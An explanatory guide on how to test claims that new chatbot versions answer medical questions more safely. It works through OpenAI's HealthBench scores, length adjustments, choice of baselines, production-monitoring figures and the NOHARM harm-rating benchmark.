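# Verifying claims that a new AI model version handles medical risks more safely

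## What it means to say a new version handles medical questions more safely

ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, is the best-known chatbot. Chatbots answer typed or spoken questions using a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue a conversation. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, from lab results to what to raise at an appointment.

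Developers replace the models behind such products several times a year, and the announcements often include a claim about health. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.2 models scored higher than GPT-5.1 on tests of mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, according to *OpenAI says new model GPT-5.2 is safer for mental health* (2025). In May 2026 it changed ChatGPT's default model and said the new one made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims (invented facts stated as true) on high-stakes prompts in areas like medicine and law, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Readers need to know which two things the company compared before they look at the percentages.

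### How a chatbot changes

A version is one fixed state of a model, identified by a name and a date. The date is necessary because developers often change a model without changing its name.

The most fundamental change is retraining, which alters the numerical weights that determine a model's answers. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated GPT-5 Instant, then the default model, on 3 October 2025 after training it to detect signs of distress and point people to crisis resources, but kept the same name.

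A developer can also leave the model's weights unchanged and edit the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation and that users normally do not see. OpenAI did this to GPT-5.2 Instant on 22 January 2026 to make it more conversational. Even a change in tone could affect a medical answer, since an instruction to sound relaxed may influence whether the reply opens with a warning or with reassurance.

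Safety filters sit outside the model and check what goes in or comes out. When the version of GPT-5.6 Sol released in August 2026 did worse than its predecessor on a test of disallowed sexual content, OpenAI applied an extra filter to stop graphic text from reaching users (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6*, 2026). The source is a system card, the report on safety tests that a developer publishes with a release.

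Answers also depend on routing, in which software decides which of several models will reply. During 2025, when a conversation showed acute distress, OpenAI sent it to one of its slower reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before replying. After the October update, it sent many of these conversations to GPT-5 Instant instead. Routing can also depend on factors unrelated to the question. From March 2026, a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, replaced GPT-5.4 Thinking once a paying user had reached a usage limit.

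Changes to a model's settings matter too. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a question at two of its settings, and accidentally did the same at a third, Extended, which people choose for harder questions. The company disclosed the mistake and reversed it on 4 February. A tester who ran a set of medical cases on Extended in December and again in late January would have compared two different configurations under the same name.

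### The model, the product and the name

Hospitals and software firms usually reach a model through a programming interface, which lets their software send it text and receive a reply. Researchers like the interface because they can run thousands of cases through it automatically, but this tests the model alone. People who use ChatGPT get the model combined with OpenAI's system prompt, filters, router and memory of earlier chats, which may make the answers better or worse. OpenAI's own figures have a similar limit. It ran its August 2026 safety tests with the system-level safeguards off and at the lowest reasoning setting, which it chose because most use happens there.

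One model name can refer to two versions at the same time. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* explains that the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol ran only in ChatGPT's ordinary chat, while the July version continued to run in Codex, the company's coding tool, and Work, its mode for longer delegated tasks. A fixed label can also later refer to a new model. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI replaces ChatGPT default model with GPT-5.5 Instant*, notes that the programming interface offered the new default as "chat-latest". Software that uses such a label can switch models without its owner changing anything.

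A release with a new name normally comes with an announcement and often a system card. The October 2026 card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has separate sections on health and mental health. An update under an old name may get two sentences in the release notes or, like the January accident, nothing for more than three weeks, which causes problems for outside auditors. Published records also do not always match. The August system card compares GPT-5.6 Sol with a "June Update" of GPT-5.5 Instant, but the *Model Release Notes* have no June entry for that model. The nearest entry is dated 28 May, and readers have to guess whether it describes the same update.

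The table lists ChatGPT's default models since August 2025.

| Default model | Announced or released | Dated updates under the same name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant | August 2025 | 3 October 2025 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | autumn 2025 | – |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 11 December 2025 | 22 January and 10 February 2026 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 3 March 2026 | 16 March 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 5 May 2026 | 28 May 2026 |
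| GPT-5.6 Sol (Plus and Pro plans); GPT-5.6 Luna (Free and Go) | 6 August 2026; Luna the same week | – |
| GPT-6 Sol (Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise); GPT-6 Luna (Free and Go) | 7 October 2026; Luna from 8 October | – |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, chat version (Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise) | 23 November 2026 | – |

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's release notes and system cards. The source for the May change is *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026), and the source for October is *ChatGPT release notes*. The last row comes from Europa Press' *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas* (2026), which lists the plans, and Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026), which describes the model as the default. The API had offered a GPT-6.2 Sol model since 17 November, the release date given in Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*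 (2026).

In total, the model's name changed seven times in under sixteen months, about once every ten weeks, and at least five other updates kept the existing name. At this pace, an outside evaluation that takes half a year from first test to publication will describe a model two or three releases old.

### What can go wrong in a medical answer

"Safer" has no single meaning in medicine. A claim may concern any of these risks:

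- Undertriage is advice to seek less urgent care than the case needs. A man with sudden weakness in one arm and slurred speech hears that he should book an appointment next week.
- Overtriage is advice to seek more urgent care than the case needs, as when a chatbot sends someone with an ordinary cold to the emergency department.
- Harmful advice would injure a person who followed it: "You missed yesterday's warfarin tablet, so take two today."
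- Harmful omission leaves out something the person needed. The chatbot explains correctly how to care for a vomiting child at home and never mentions the signs of dehydration that call for a doctor.
- Invented facts include a dose, a drug interaction or a clinical trial that does not exist.
- A poor response to a mental-health crisis might offer tips for better sleep to someone who has just hinted at suicide, or agree with a delusion.

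One answer can contain several of these at once, and a change that reduces one can increase another. Suppose a man of 58 tells a chatbot that he has had pressure in his chest for twenty minutes and that it is spreading to his jaw. A woman of 24 tells it that she has a sharp chest pain that began after she lifted weights and hurts more when she presses on the spot. The old version tells both to rest and to see a doctor if the pain lasts, which is reasonable for the woman but could kill the man. The new version tells both to call an ambulance. Undertriage has fallen and overtriage has risen, but a test that counts correct answers gives each version one out of two. Most clinicians would prefer the new version on these two cases. They might not if it told every young person with a strained muscle to call an ambulance, because needless emergency visits cost money, crowd out other patients and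 teach people to ignore the advice.

### How testers compare two versions

The usual test item is a vignette, a short written patient case. For example, a 45-year-old woman has had a fever and a stiff neck since this morning and asks what to do. Testers score the reply with a rubric, a list of criteria written by physicians. Here the rubric might give credit for urging emergency care at once and deduct points for suggesting that she wait until tomorrow. HealthBench, OpenAI's health test, applies such rubrics to whole conversations. Since physicians cannot read every answer to thousands of items, testers generally use an automated grader, a language model that scores another model's answers. The grader is quick and cheap, but its mistakes directly affect the result.

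Every claim of improvement also needs a baseline, the earlier version used for comparison. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the default model as it stood on 15 August 2025 with the one launched on 3 October. On a new test of conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, the share of replies that stayed within OpenAI's policies rose from 0.273 to 0.926. But the rate of hallucinations, or invented facts, also rose slightly, from 0.49 to 0.52, on SimpleQA, a general, non-medical test of about four thousand short factual questions.

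Part of the mental-health gain, from 0.273 to 0.926, reflects how OpenAI picked the test cases. It built the test around cases its existing models were handling badly, so an older version was almost guaranteed to score low. The gain may well be real, but it does not measure how much safer an average conversation became.

### Four kinds of claim

Announcements tend to run together four statements that need different evidence. OpenAI's health announcement of June 2026, about GPT-5.5 Instant, makes three of them.

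The easiest evidence to produce is a higher test score. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant did much better than GPT-5.3 Instant on a combination of health tests, including HealthBench. To support a claim about safety, a developer would have to test both versions on the same items, at the settings people really use, with the same grader, and find a difference too large to be due to chance. The items would also have to contain the relevant risk. If a rubric rewards accuracy, completeness and clear communication together, the total can rise because explanations got fuller, even if the model misses as many emergencies as before. A reader also cannot safely take the old score from an old document, because OpenAI warns that its graders, datasets and policies change, so scores in earlier system cards are generally not comparable with new ones.

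A lower rate of harmful answers is a stronger claim, because harmful answers are what people fear. It requires a definition of harm, a count for each version out of a stated total, and raters who do not know which version they are reading. The counts matter because a relative fall of 52.5% could mean that false claims went from 40 in every hundred to 19, or from two to just under one. An answer with one error among thirty claims also has a lower error rate per claim than an answer with one error among ten, but the patient may act on the error in either. In its August tests, OpenAI measured both the share of claims that were false and the share of answers with at least one false claim, which is better than measuring only one.

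The physician comparison in the June announcement comes closest to this standard. OpenAI asked physicians to answer representative health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel rated 3,500 responses, made up of the physicians' answers and those of successive models. The panel found fewer missed red flags (symptoms that point to an emergency) and fewer missing referrals in GPT-5.5 Instant's answers than in those of older models or the physicians. These failures correspond to undertriage and omission. However, the announcement gives no rates for them and does not distinguish a missed heart attack from a missed suggestion to see a dermatologist.

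A claim that a new version causes fewer problems in live traffic rests on production monitoring, which checks the answers real users receive. Monitoring can catch problems that tests missed. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to o4-mini within a week because automated tools had detected a rise in flagged content. In June 2026, the company reported that the share of health responses with at least one flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. Before crediting a new version with that drop, one would want to know that the monitor was equally good at catching errors in both versions' answers and that people asked similar questions throughout. The two months also included the switch to GPT-5.5 Instant on 5 May and the update of 28 May, so the figure does not show the effect of any single version. A monitor for factual errors can also pass an answer that is accurate but leaves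 out the advice to call an ambulance.

Results from live traffic can also differ from test results. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users.

The June announcement does not address the last kind of claim, that patients have better outcomes. To support that claim, a developer would have to show that people who consulted the new version came to less harm than people who consulted the old one, for example through fewer late diagnoses or overdoses. Good answers do not guarantee this, because people leave out symptoms, misread advice or ignore it. The most convincing design would randomly assign users to one version or the other, then find out what care they sought and what happened to them. Such a trial would need a great many participants, because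 serious harm follows only a small fraction of conversations. It would also need access to their medical records, with their consent. The developer would have to keep both versions running unchanged until the trial ended, which is difficult when a new version comes out every ten weeks.

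## Checking a developer's claim against its own figures

On 18 June 2026 OpenAI announced "a substantial step forward in health" with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI reported that the new model did about as well on a combination of health tests as the company's slower and more expensive Thinking models, and that physicians rated its answers above those of older models and above answers written by other physicians. It also reported that the share of health responses with at least one flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% over two months.

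OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published six weeks before the June announcement, gives health scores for that model and the three Instant models before it. An outsider can use this card and the one for the Thinking model to check much of the announcement without running any tests.

### How HealthBench produces a score

The main test in these documents is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. It has 5,000 conversations between a chatbot and a patient or health worker. Each ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes the reply. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with more than 48,000 criteria in total, and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points depending on how much it mattered. A reply's score is the points it earned divided by the maximum possible.

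The rubric for the 45-year-old woman with a fever and a stiff neck might give 10 points for telling her to go to an emergency department now, 6 for explaining that these can be signs of meningitis, 4 for asking about a rash or confusion, and 5 for describing in plain words what the hospital will do. It might take off 9 for suggesting that she wait until tomorrow. A reply that says only "Go to an emergency department now" earns 10 points out of 25, or 40%. A reply that does everything else well but never tells her how soon to go is more dangerous, yet it earns 15 points, or 60%.

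An automated grader, which in the original test was GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, marks whether an answer meets each criterion. OpenAI found that the grader's verdicts agreed with physicians' about as well as physicians' verdicts agreed with one another. In five of the test's seven subject areas, the grader's agreement with physicians was higher than the average physician's. The comparison covered 34 criteria that recur across many conversations, but not the thousands that physicians wrote for single cases. Physicians also disagreed with one another fairly often, so a grader can match their level of agreement and still get many individual verdicts wrong.

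OpenAI reports three variants alongside the full test. HealthBench Hard is a set of 1,000 conversations that models handled badly in 2025. HealthBench Consensus uses only the 34 recurring criteria and applies each only where several physicians agreed it was relevant. These criteria cover behaviour such as sending someone with an emergency to hospital, so Consensus is the closest of the four to a safety test.

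HealthBench Professional, the newest, covers clinicians' work in advising on care, writing documents and looking up research. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*, physicians wrote the conversations and reviewed the material in several stages, and OpenAI selected examples partly for their difficulty. Its grader is GPT-5.4, according to a footnote in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a later model, so the 2025 agreement check does not cover that grader.

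### Correcting for longer answers

Longer answers tend to meet more criteria. A paragraph about hospital tests would raise the score of the terse reply above without making the woman any safer. To correct for this, OpenAI ran several of its models at different levels of wordiness and estimated how many points the extra length brought. It now reports a length-adjusted score, which leaves answers of 2,000 characters alone, takes points off longer ones and adds points to shorter ones:

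adjusted score = raw score − rate × (average length − 2,000) ÷ 500

The rate is 2.99 points on HealthBench, 3.92 on Hard, 1.47 on Professional and only 0.20 on Consensus.

OpenAI adjusts HealthBench scores for length by adding 2.99 points for every 500 characters that a model's average answer falls below 2,000. GPT-5.3 Instant had a raw score of 47.9 and averaged 1,724 characters, 276 below 2,000. The adjustment adds 276/500 × 2.99, or 1.65 points, for a total of 49.55, which OpenAI reports as 49.6. GPT-5.5 Instant averaged 1,922 characters, so its raw score of 50.9 rises by only 0.47, to 51.4. The raw gain between the two versions is 3.0 points and the adjusted gain is 1.8, so by OpenAI's estimate, 1.2 points of the raw gain came from longer answers.

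Repeating this arithmetic can expose mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers the Thinking model, gives the average answer length on HealthBench Professional as 3,818 characters in the table and 3,893 in the text below it. Only 3,818 is consistent with the reported score.

The adjustment also has a safety weakness, because it raises the scores of shorter answers regardless of what they leave out. A version that drops a 200-character warning about dehydration loses the points for that criterion but gets 1.2 points back on HealthBench for being shorter.

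### Choosing another baseline

The table gives the length-adjusted scores from the two cards.

| Version | Professional | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 37.6 | 49.6 | 21.6 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 35.7 | 50.6 | 23.3 | 94.9 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 32.9 | 49.6 | 20.2 | 94.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 38.4 | 51.4 | 22.9 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 51.8 | 56.5 | 31.5 | 95.6 |

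OpenAI compares GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant, the version it replaced (there was no GPT-5.4 Instant). This is the right baseline for finding out whether ChatGPT's free users got better answers in May than in April. But GPT-5.3 Instant was the weakest of the four Instant models. It scored lowest on three of the tests and tied for lowest on HealthBench itself.

The improvement shrinks when the new model is compared with an older baseline. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.5 Instant gained 5.5 points over GPT-5.3 Instant but only 0.8 over GPT-5.1 Instant, released the previous autumn. The other 4.7 points made up for what the two versions in between had lost. On HealthBench Hard, the new model scored 22.9, slightly below GPT-5.2 Instant's 23.3. OpenAI gives no margins of error for these scores, so gains or losses of less than a point could be noise.

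Both baselines are valid, but they are useful to different people. A software firm that tested GPT-5.1 Instant in late 2025 and built a tool for clinicians on it would see two declines on HealthBench Professional, followed by a recovery. The firm would not learn about the declines from an announcement that mentions only the latest change.

The Consensus scores matter most for a claim about safety. In June OpenAI listed "recognizing when urgent care may be needed" among the improvements, and the Consensus criteria include this. Yet the score rose only from 94.6 to 94.7, and GPT-5.1 Instant had scored 95.2. The model may still have improved on emergencies, since a gain there could disappear in an average over 34 criteria, and a test on which every model scores about 95 leaves little room for a higher score. Separate scores for the emergency criteria would show whether it improved, but OpenAI's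 cards contain only the total.

The biggest gain, meanwhile, came on the test of clinicians' work, although the announcement was mainly about people asking ChatGPT about their own health.

### Parity with the Thinking models

The claim of parity fits the table less well. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.5 Thinking scores 13.4 points higher than GPT-5.5 Instant, more than twice the gain OpenAI announced. The simple averages across the four tests are 49.3 for GPT-5.3 Instant, 51.9 for GPT-5.5 Instant, 56.9 for the older GPT-5.4 Thinking and 58.9 for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

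Given OpenAI's wording, both sets of figures could be right. It claimed similar performance on "an aggregate of health evaluations" that included HealthBench Professional, and the aggregate may also contain tests it has not published. It compared performance relative to cost, so the comparison may have included the Thinking models at their cheaper settings, where they spend less time on a question.

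OpenAI had also updated GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May, after the system card came out. The release notes quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* describe answers that are easier to read, more natural and less often too long or full of bullet points. Such a change seems unlikely to add 13 points. OpenAI could settle the matter by listing the tests in the aggregate and the score on each.

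The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says* made the claim stronger by reporting that the model matched the most expensive Thinking models on tests like HealthBench and HealthBench Professional. The system cards show that it did not match them on those two tests, at least as it stood in May.

Anyone who wanted to test the claim in June had little time. *GPT-5.5 Instant Update (2026-06-24)* (2026), from the tracking site Tech Dev Notes, recorded another change to the model six days after the announcement, this time to how it identifies a user's goal and keeps track of a long conversation. This is probably the "June Update", which has no entry in OpenAI's release notes. However, the health table in OpenAI's August system card repeats the May scores for GPT-5.5 Instant exactly, including the average answer lengths, so it almost certainly describes the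 model as it was in May.

### The physicians' ratings

In OpenAI's second result, a panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both rival models on accuracy, communication, completeness, instruction following and help with health decisions. The ratings did not rely on an automated grader, so they are a useful check on HealthBench.

The figures are weaker evidence about the change from the previous version. According to The Decoder, the older model in OpenAI's chart was GPT-4o, released in May 2024. Beating GPT-4o shows progress over two years, but it doesn't show how much of that progress came with the switch from GPT-5.3 Instant.

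Length could have influenced the ratings as well. OpenAI considers a length correction necessary for HealthBench but reports none for the panel. A chatbot may write five paragraphs where a physician types five sentences, and a rater judging completeness will probably prefer the longer answer. Length and layout could also reveal which answers came from a chatbot, even if nobody told the raters. One remedy would be to compare only answers of similar length. It would also help to know how many of the 3,500 reviewed responses came from each source, since far fewer than 3,500 may have come from the new model.

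### What a 71% fall can mean

OpenAI published the 71% reduction without the rates before and after it. If the share of responses that were flagged fell from 1% to 0.29%, then flagged responses fell from 10,000 to 2,900 per million. If the share fell from 10% to 2.9%, they fell from 100,000 to 29,000 per million. Both are 71% reductions, but the 29,000 flagged responses remaining in the second case are almost three times the 10,000 in the first case before the improvement.

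The figure also depends on the monitor's mistakes, and OpenAI has published no error rate for it. A monitor that misses half of all errors in both periods would still give the right percentage fall, but one that misses a larger share of errors in the newer answers would exaggerate it. That could easily happen, because better models tend to make subtler mistakes, and software detects an impossible dose more readily than advice from an outdated guideline. False alarms at a constant rate make the fall look smaller than it was. If 0.2% of responses set off a false alarm in both periods, and flags fell from 1% to 0.29%, then flags for real errors fell from 0.8% to 0.09%, or by 89%, which is more than OpenAI claimed.

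The overall flag rate also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose the monitor flags 5% of answers about drug doses and 0.5% of answers about diet and exercise. If questions about doses go from 30% of health traffic to 10%, the overall rate drops by almost half, from 1.85% to 0.95%, with no change in the model.

Shorter answers can also lower the share of flagged responses, because a response counts once however many errors it contains, and fewer claims mean fewer chances of a flag. If one claim in a hundred is wrong, 18% of answers with twenty claims contain an error, against 11% of answers with twelve. The May update, in the middle of the two-month period, reduced overlong answers. The reverse happened with the Thinking model. OpenAI found that its individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often because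 each response made more claims.

Several modest effects can combine into a large fall in the measured error rate. If the model really halved its errors on comparable questions, easier questions cut the rate by another fifth, and the monitor went from catching 80% of errors to catching 58%, the measured rate would fall by 71% (0.5 × 0.8 × 58/80 = 0.29).

OpenAI published better evidence of improved factual accuracy at the launch in May, when it compared GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant on chosen sets of prompts, which removes the problem of a changing mix. The newer model made 52.5% fewer false claims on high-stakes prompts and 37.3% fewer on difficult conversations that users had reported for factual errors. Both reductions are smaller than the monitor's 71%, though they are based on single claims and the monitor's figure is based on whole responses. The high-stakes set also mixes medical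 prompts with legal and financial ones, so the medical share of the improvement is unknown. It seems fair to conclude that the new model made fewer factual errors, but that 71% is a poor guide to the reduction in errors about health.

The Decoder wrote that the rate of incorrect health statements had dropped by 71%. OpenAI's claim was narrower because it was about responses flagged for possible errors, and a single response may contain many statements.

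### OpenAI's case for its methods

OpenAI has good reasons for measuring health performance this way. Multiple-choice medical exams are easy to mark but very unlike a message from a worried person who leaves out half the relevant facts. HealthBench uses realistic conversations, and physicians decide what a good answer contains. More than 260 physicians in 60 countries have reviewed over 700,000 example responses for the company. Production monitoring covers the questions people really ask, which no prepared test can do.

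The company publishes more than many developers do, and it has also made its own results look less impressive. Its length adjustment cut the HealthBench gain in May from 3.0 points to 1.8, and it rescored the older models when it changed its implementation of the test. Without the scores for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 Instant, nobody could have noticed that GPT-5.3 Instant was a low point.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) argues for using HealthBench Professional over the original HealthBench. OpenAI believes the best models are nearing the original's noise ceiling, the level above which score differences mostly reflect flaws in the rubrics and the grader. In its internal testing, gains on Professional were much better at predicting gains on other tests that it had held back. This is a sensible reason to prefer Professional, but outsiders cannot check it without knowing what the other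 tests were. Predicting other test scores also does not show that a test predicts harm to patients.

OpenAI uses feedback from the physician network both to improve the models and to write the criteria for judging them. A model can therefore score higher by learning these physicians' preferences, including preferences about style that have little to do with safety.

### Later versions, and other developers

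Scores have risen quickly since June. The next table gives the length-adjusted results for the main versions that followed.

| Version | Professional | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 60.5 | 57.0 | 33.1 | 95.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, July 2026 | 55.7 | 55.8 | 32.0 | 95.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 31.4 | 95.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 | 44.1 | 53.3 | 28.7 | 94.8 |
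| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 64.7 | 58.3 | 36.6 | 95.5 |

The August versions replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. Paying users got GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 15.6 points higher on HealthBench Professional, nearly three times the gain OpenAI had called substantial in June. Its answers on the other three tests were also shorter. Free users got GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 5.7 points higher on HealthBench Professional.

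Versions of a model with the same name can score differently. "GPT-5.6 Luna" scored 55.7 on Professional in its July version and 44.1 in the August version that answered free users' questions. Part of the gap may come from the reasoning setting. OpenAI gives each model's best score at any setting on its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, but it did not specify which setting it used for HealthBench in the August card.

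Consensus scores stayed between 94.4 and 96.3 for every OpenAI model in these cards, from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, while Professional scores rose from 46.2 for GPT-5 to 64.7 for Astra. If OpenAI is right about a noise ceiling, the missing Consensus points are largely due to disputed criteria and grading errors. But they could also include serious failures that recur from version to version. Someone would have to read the failed answers to find out.

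GPT-6 Astra's score on Professional changed after release. The launch page listed it as 63.4. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected the system card for a misconfigured test, and the card now lists 64.7. If the misconfiguration explains the whole difference, it changed the score by 1.3 points, which is more than GPT-5.5 Instant's lead over GPT-5.1 Instant.

Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models are harder to compare from version to version on this test. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and reported 60.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 58.1 for the newer Fable 5.1. This apparent decline is hard to interpret because the Fable 5.1 score comes from a mixture of two models. When Fable 5.1's provider refused a request, OpenAI substituted an answer from Claude Opus 5, which scored 56.4 on its own. OpenAI's table includes only one Gemini model, Gemini 3.8 Flash at 52.1, so it can't be used to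 compare Gemini versions.

Anthropic also reports HealthBench results in its own system cards, but the benchmark site LLM Reference warns that these are not comparable with OpenAI's scores. For example, *HealthBench Professional* on LLM Stats, another benchmark site, lists Claude Fable 5 at 66.0, which is 5.1 points above OpenAI's figure for the same model. A buyer should compare two scores only if one organisation produced both with the same grader and length adjustment.

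### Ninety-nine percent safe

OpenAI's most recent health claims concern products for professionals. On 16 November 2026, it introduced agents that operate hospital software by clicking and typing. *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of copying details from a patient's record into an insurer's website to request approval for an MRI scan. Pennic (2026) reports in *HLTH26* that reviewers rated 99% of GPT-6 Astra's actions clinically safe across 325 simulated inbox tasks, and that physicians found the agent very or extremely helpful in 93% of 646 assessments. In one task, the agent read a child's fracture notes and weight records and drafted instructions for giving ibuprofen, which it left unsent for a clinician to check.

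An absolute rate with a stated number of tasks is more informative than a percentage fall. If 99% refers to whole tasks, about three of the 325 went wrong, and a clinic with 1,000 such tasks a day could expect around ten unsafe drafts daily. The number that reach a patient would depend on how carefully staff read them. OpenAI ran the model at maximum reasoning effort, so a hospital that chooses a cheaper setting may get worse results.

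The 99% is not evidence of improvement, because the report gives no result for an earlier version on the same tasks. TechTarget reported that before the release of ChatGPT for Clinicians, an earlier product, physicians tried 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. That figure can't be compared with the 99%, because those physicians were rating chat answers from their daily work, while the November reviewers were rating an agent's actions in simulated records.

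A product can also score very differently from the model inside it. Neowin's *OpenAI launches 'ChatGPT for Clinicians' to streamline medical workflows* reports that ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional with GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 alone scored 48.1 in OpenAI's system card. If both figures include the length adjustment, the rest of the product added about 11 points, twice the gain from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant.

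### Questions to put to any such claim

- Which dated version produced each figure, and is it the version people are using now?
- How does the new version compare with the one we approved, and with the best earlier version, as well as with its immediate predecessor?
- Which tests went into a combined score, and what was the result on each?
- How long were the old and new answers, and how much of the gain remains after adjusting for length?
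- In how many cases, out of how many, did each version give dangerous advice or miss an emergency?
- Who or what graded the answers, and how often did the grader pass a dangerous one from each version?
- If a rate fell by some percentage, what was it before and after? Were the questions and the monitor the same throughout?
- Which reasoning setting, search tools and safeguards did the testers use, and will our users have them?
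- Did the tests involve patients' questions or clinicians' tasks, and which of these do we need?
- Which health results in the system card are missing from the announcement? In May 2026, for example, the share of acceptable replies in simulated conversations about self-harm went from 0.924 to 0.913.

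## Choosing tests that measure harm to patients

A hospital cannot use a higher HealthBench total to estimate how many patients a new version would put at risk. Tests that come closer to measuring that number take more work. A developer can give a model a medical exam in an afternoon, while a trial in working clinics can involve tens of thousands of patient visits.

### Exam questions

MedQA, one of the most widely used tests, consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Google's Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on it in 2023. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a paper proposing a panel of automated graders for medical answers, contrasts such scores with a physician-led evaluation in which 5% to 13% of chatbot responses to real patients' questions were unsafe.

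The two results are compatible because an exam leaves out most of what makes an answer dangerous. The question contains all the relevant facts and lists the possible answers. A wrong choice loses one mark whether it would lead to an unnecessary blood test or to the patient's death. An exam might ask which test a doctor should order next for the 45-year-old woman with a fever and a stiff neck. A model that picks the lumbar puncture has shown that it recognises possible meningitis, but not that it would tell the woman to leave for the hospital now if she were at home and hoping to go to bed.

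Exams are still useful for detecting problems, though a ten-point rise in score is poor evidence of safety. If a new version scores ten points lower than the old one, something has probably gone wrong and the developer should find out what.

### Rating the harm in each recommendation

NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) measures harm directly. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, introduced the test, and they expanded it considerably in 2026. It works like this:

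1. The team started from 4,356 questions that primary care doctors had sent electronically to specialists at Stanford Health Care. Physicians picked out 149, changed details so that nobody could identify the patients, and kept 100, ten from each of ten specialties.
2. For each case, specialists chose ten changes that make it look different without affecting the right advice, such as an extra item in the medical history. This produced 1,000 variants, for a total of 1,100 tasks.
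3. Eight language models suggested good and bad actions for each case. After merging duplicates, the team had 4,249 options, or about 42 per case. A typical one is to start a named antibiotic at a stated dose for five days.
4. Three physicians from a panel of 29 independently rated each option from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means the doctor should do it, 3 or less means the doctor should not, and anything in between is uncertain.
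5. The model under test writes a plan in its own words. An automated grader splits the plan into separate actions and matches them to the rated options, and another language model checks the matching.

The ratings also determine how serious a mistake is. Leaving out an action rated 9 counts as a potentially severe harm, an 8 as moderate and a 7 as mild. Likewise, recommending an action rated 1 is a severe error and recommending one rated 3 is a mild one. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. If one disagreed, it drops to moderate. For the woman with the stiff neck, "go to the emergency department now" would presumably get three 9s, so a plan without it would contain a severe omission even if every sentence in it were true.

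Depending on the model, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error. Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary doctor who recommends nothing, who made severe errors in 37% of cases. Every model did better than this, which matters to people who would otherwise wait months for a specialist. A test can also compare models with the opposite extreme, a policy of escalating every patient. In *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a safety test from the health software company Cortico, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B scored worse than that policy.

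More than 80% of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, which is a reason for caution about any claim based only on a count of false statements, like OpenAI's figure for responses flagged for factual problems.

The omission figures also have weaknesses. Wu and colleagues found that their grader was very strict and often marked an action as missing when the plan implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the plan might provide without prompting. The severe-harm rate therefore describes what could happen if someone followed the plan exactly and did nothing else, so a rate of 2.9% does not mean that 29 in every 1,000 patients would be harmed.

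#### Do newer versions do better?

Wu and colleagues tested 45 language models, including older ones, and published scores for individual models, so a buyer can look up two versions from the same family. They report the range across models but not a general trend within families. *The Medical AI Superintelligence Test and NOHARM*, a summary of the first edition by the consultancy Cytel, reported that a model's age and size did not predict its safety. The latest version of a familiar model may therefore not be the safest one.

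Small differences between versions are also hard to detect with this test. The eleven forms of a case are so similar that a model tends to get all of them right or all of them wrong. Wu and colleagues put the correlation within a case at 0.5 to 0.85. By the usual formula, the 1,100 tasks then give about as much information as 116 to 183 independent ones. If the old version made severe errors in 6% of cases and the new one in 3%, the improvement would amount to a handful of patients.

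NOHARM is cheap enough to repeat at every release. The ARISE Network's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, which runs the test for developers who submit a model, estimates the computing cost of a full run at $125 to $400. The old and new versions need the same instructions. When Wu and colleagues also prompted models to give complete recommendations, general-purpose models improved and specialised clinical tools got worse.

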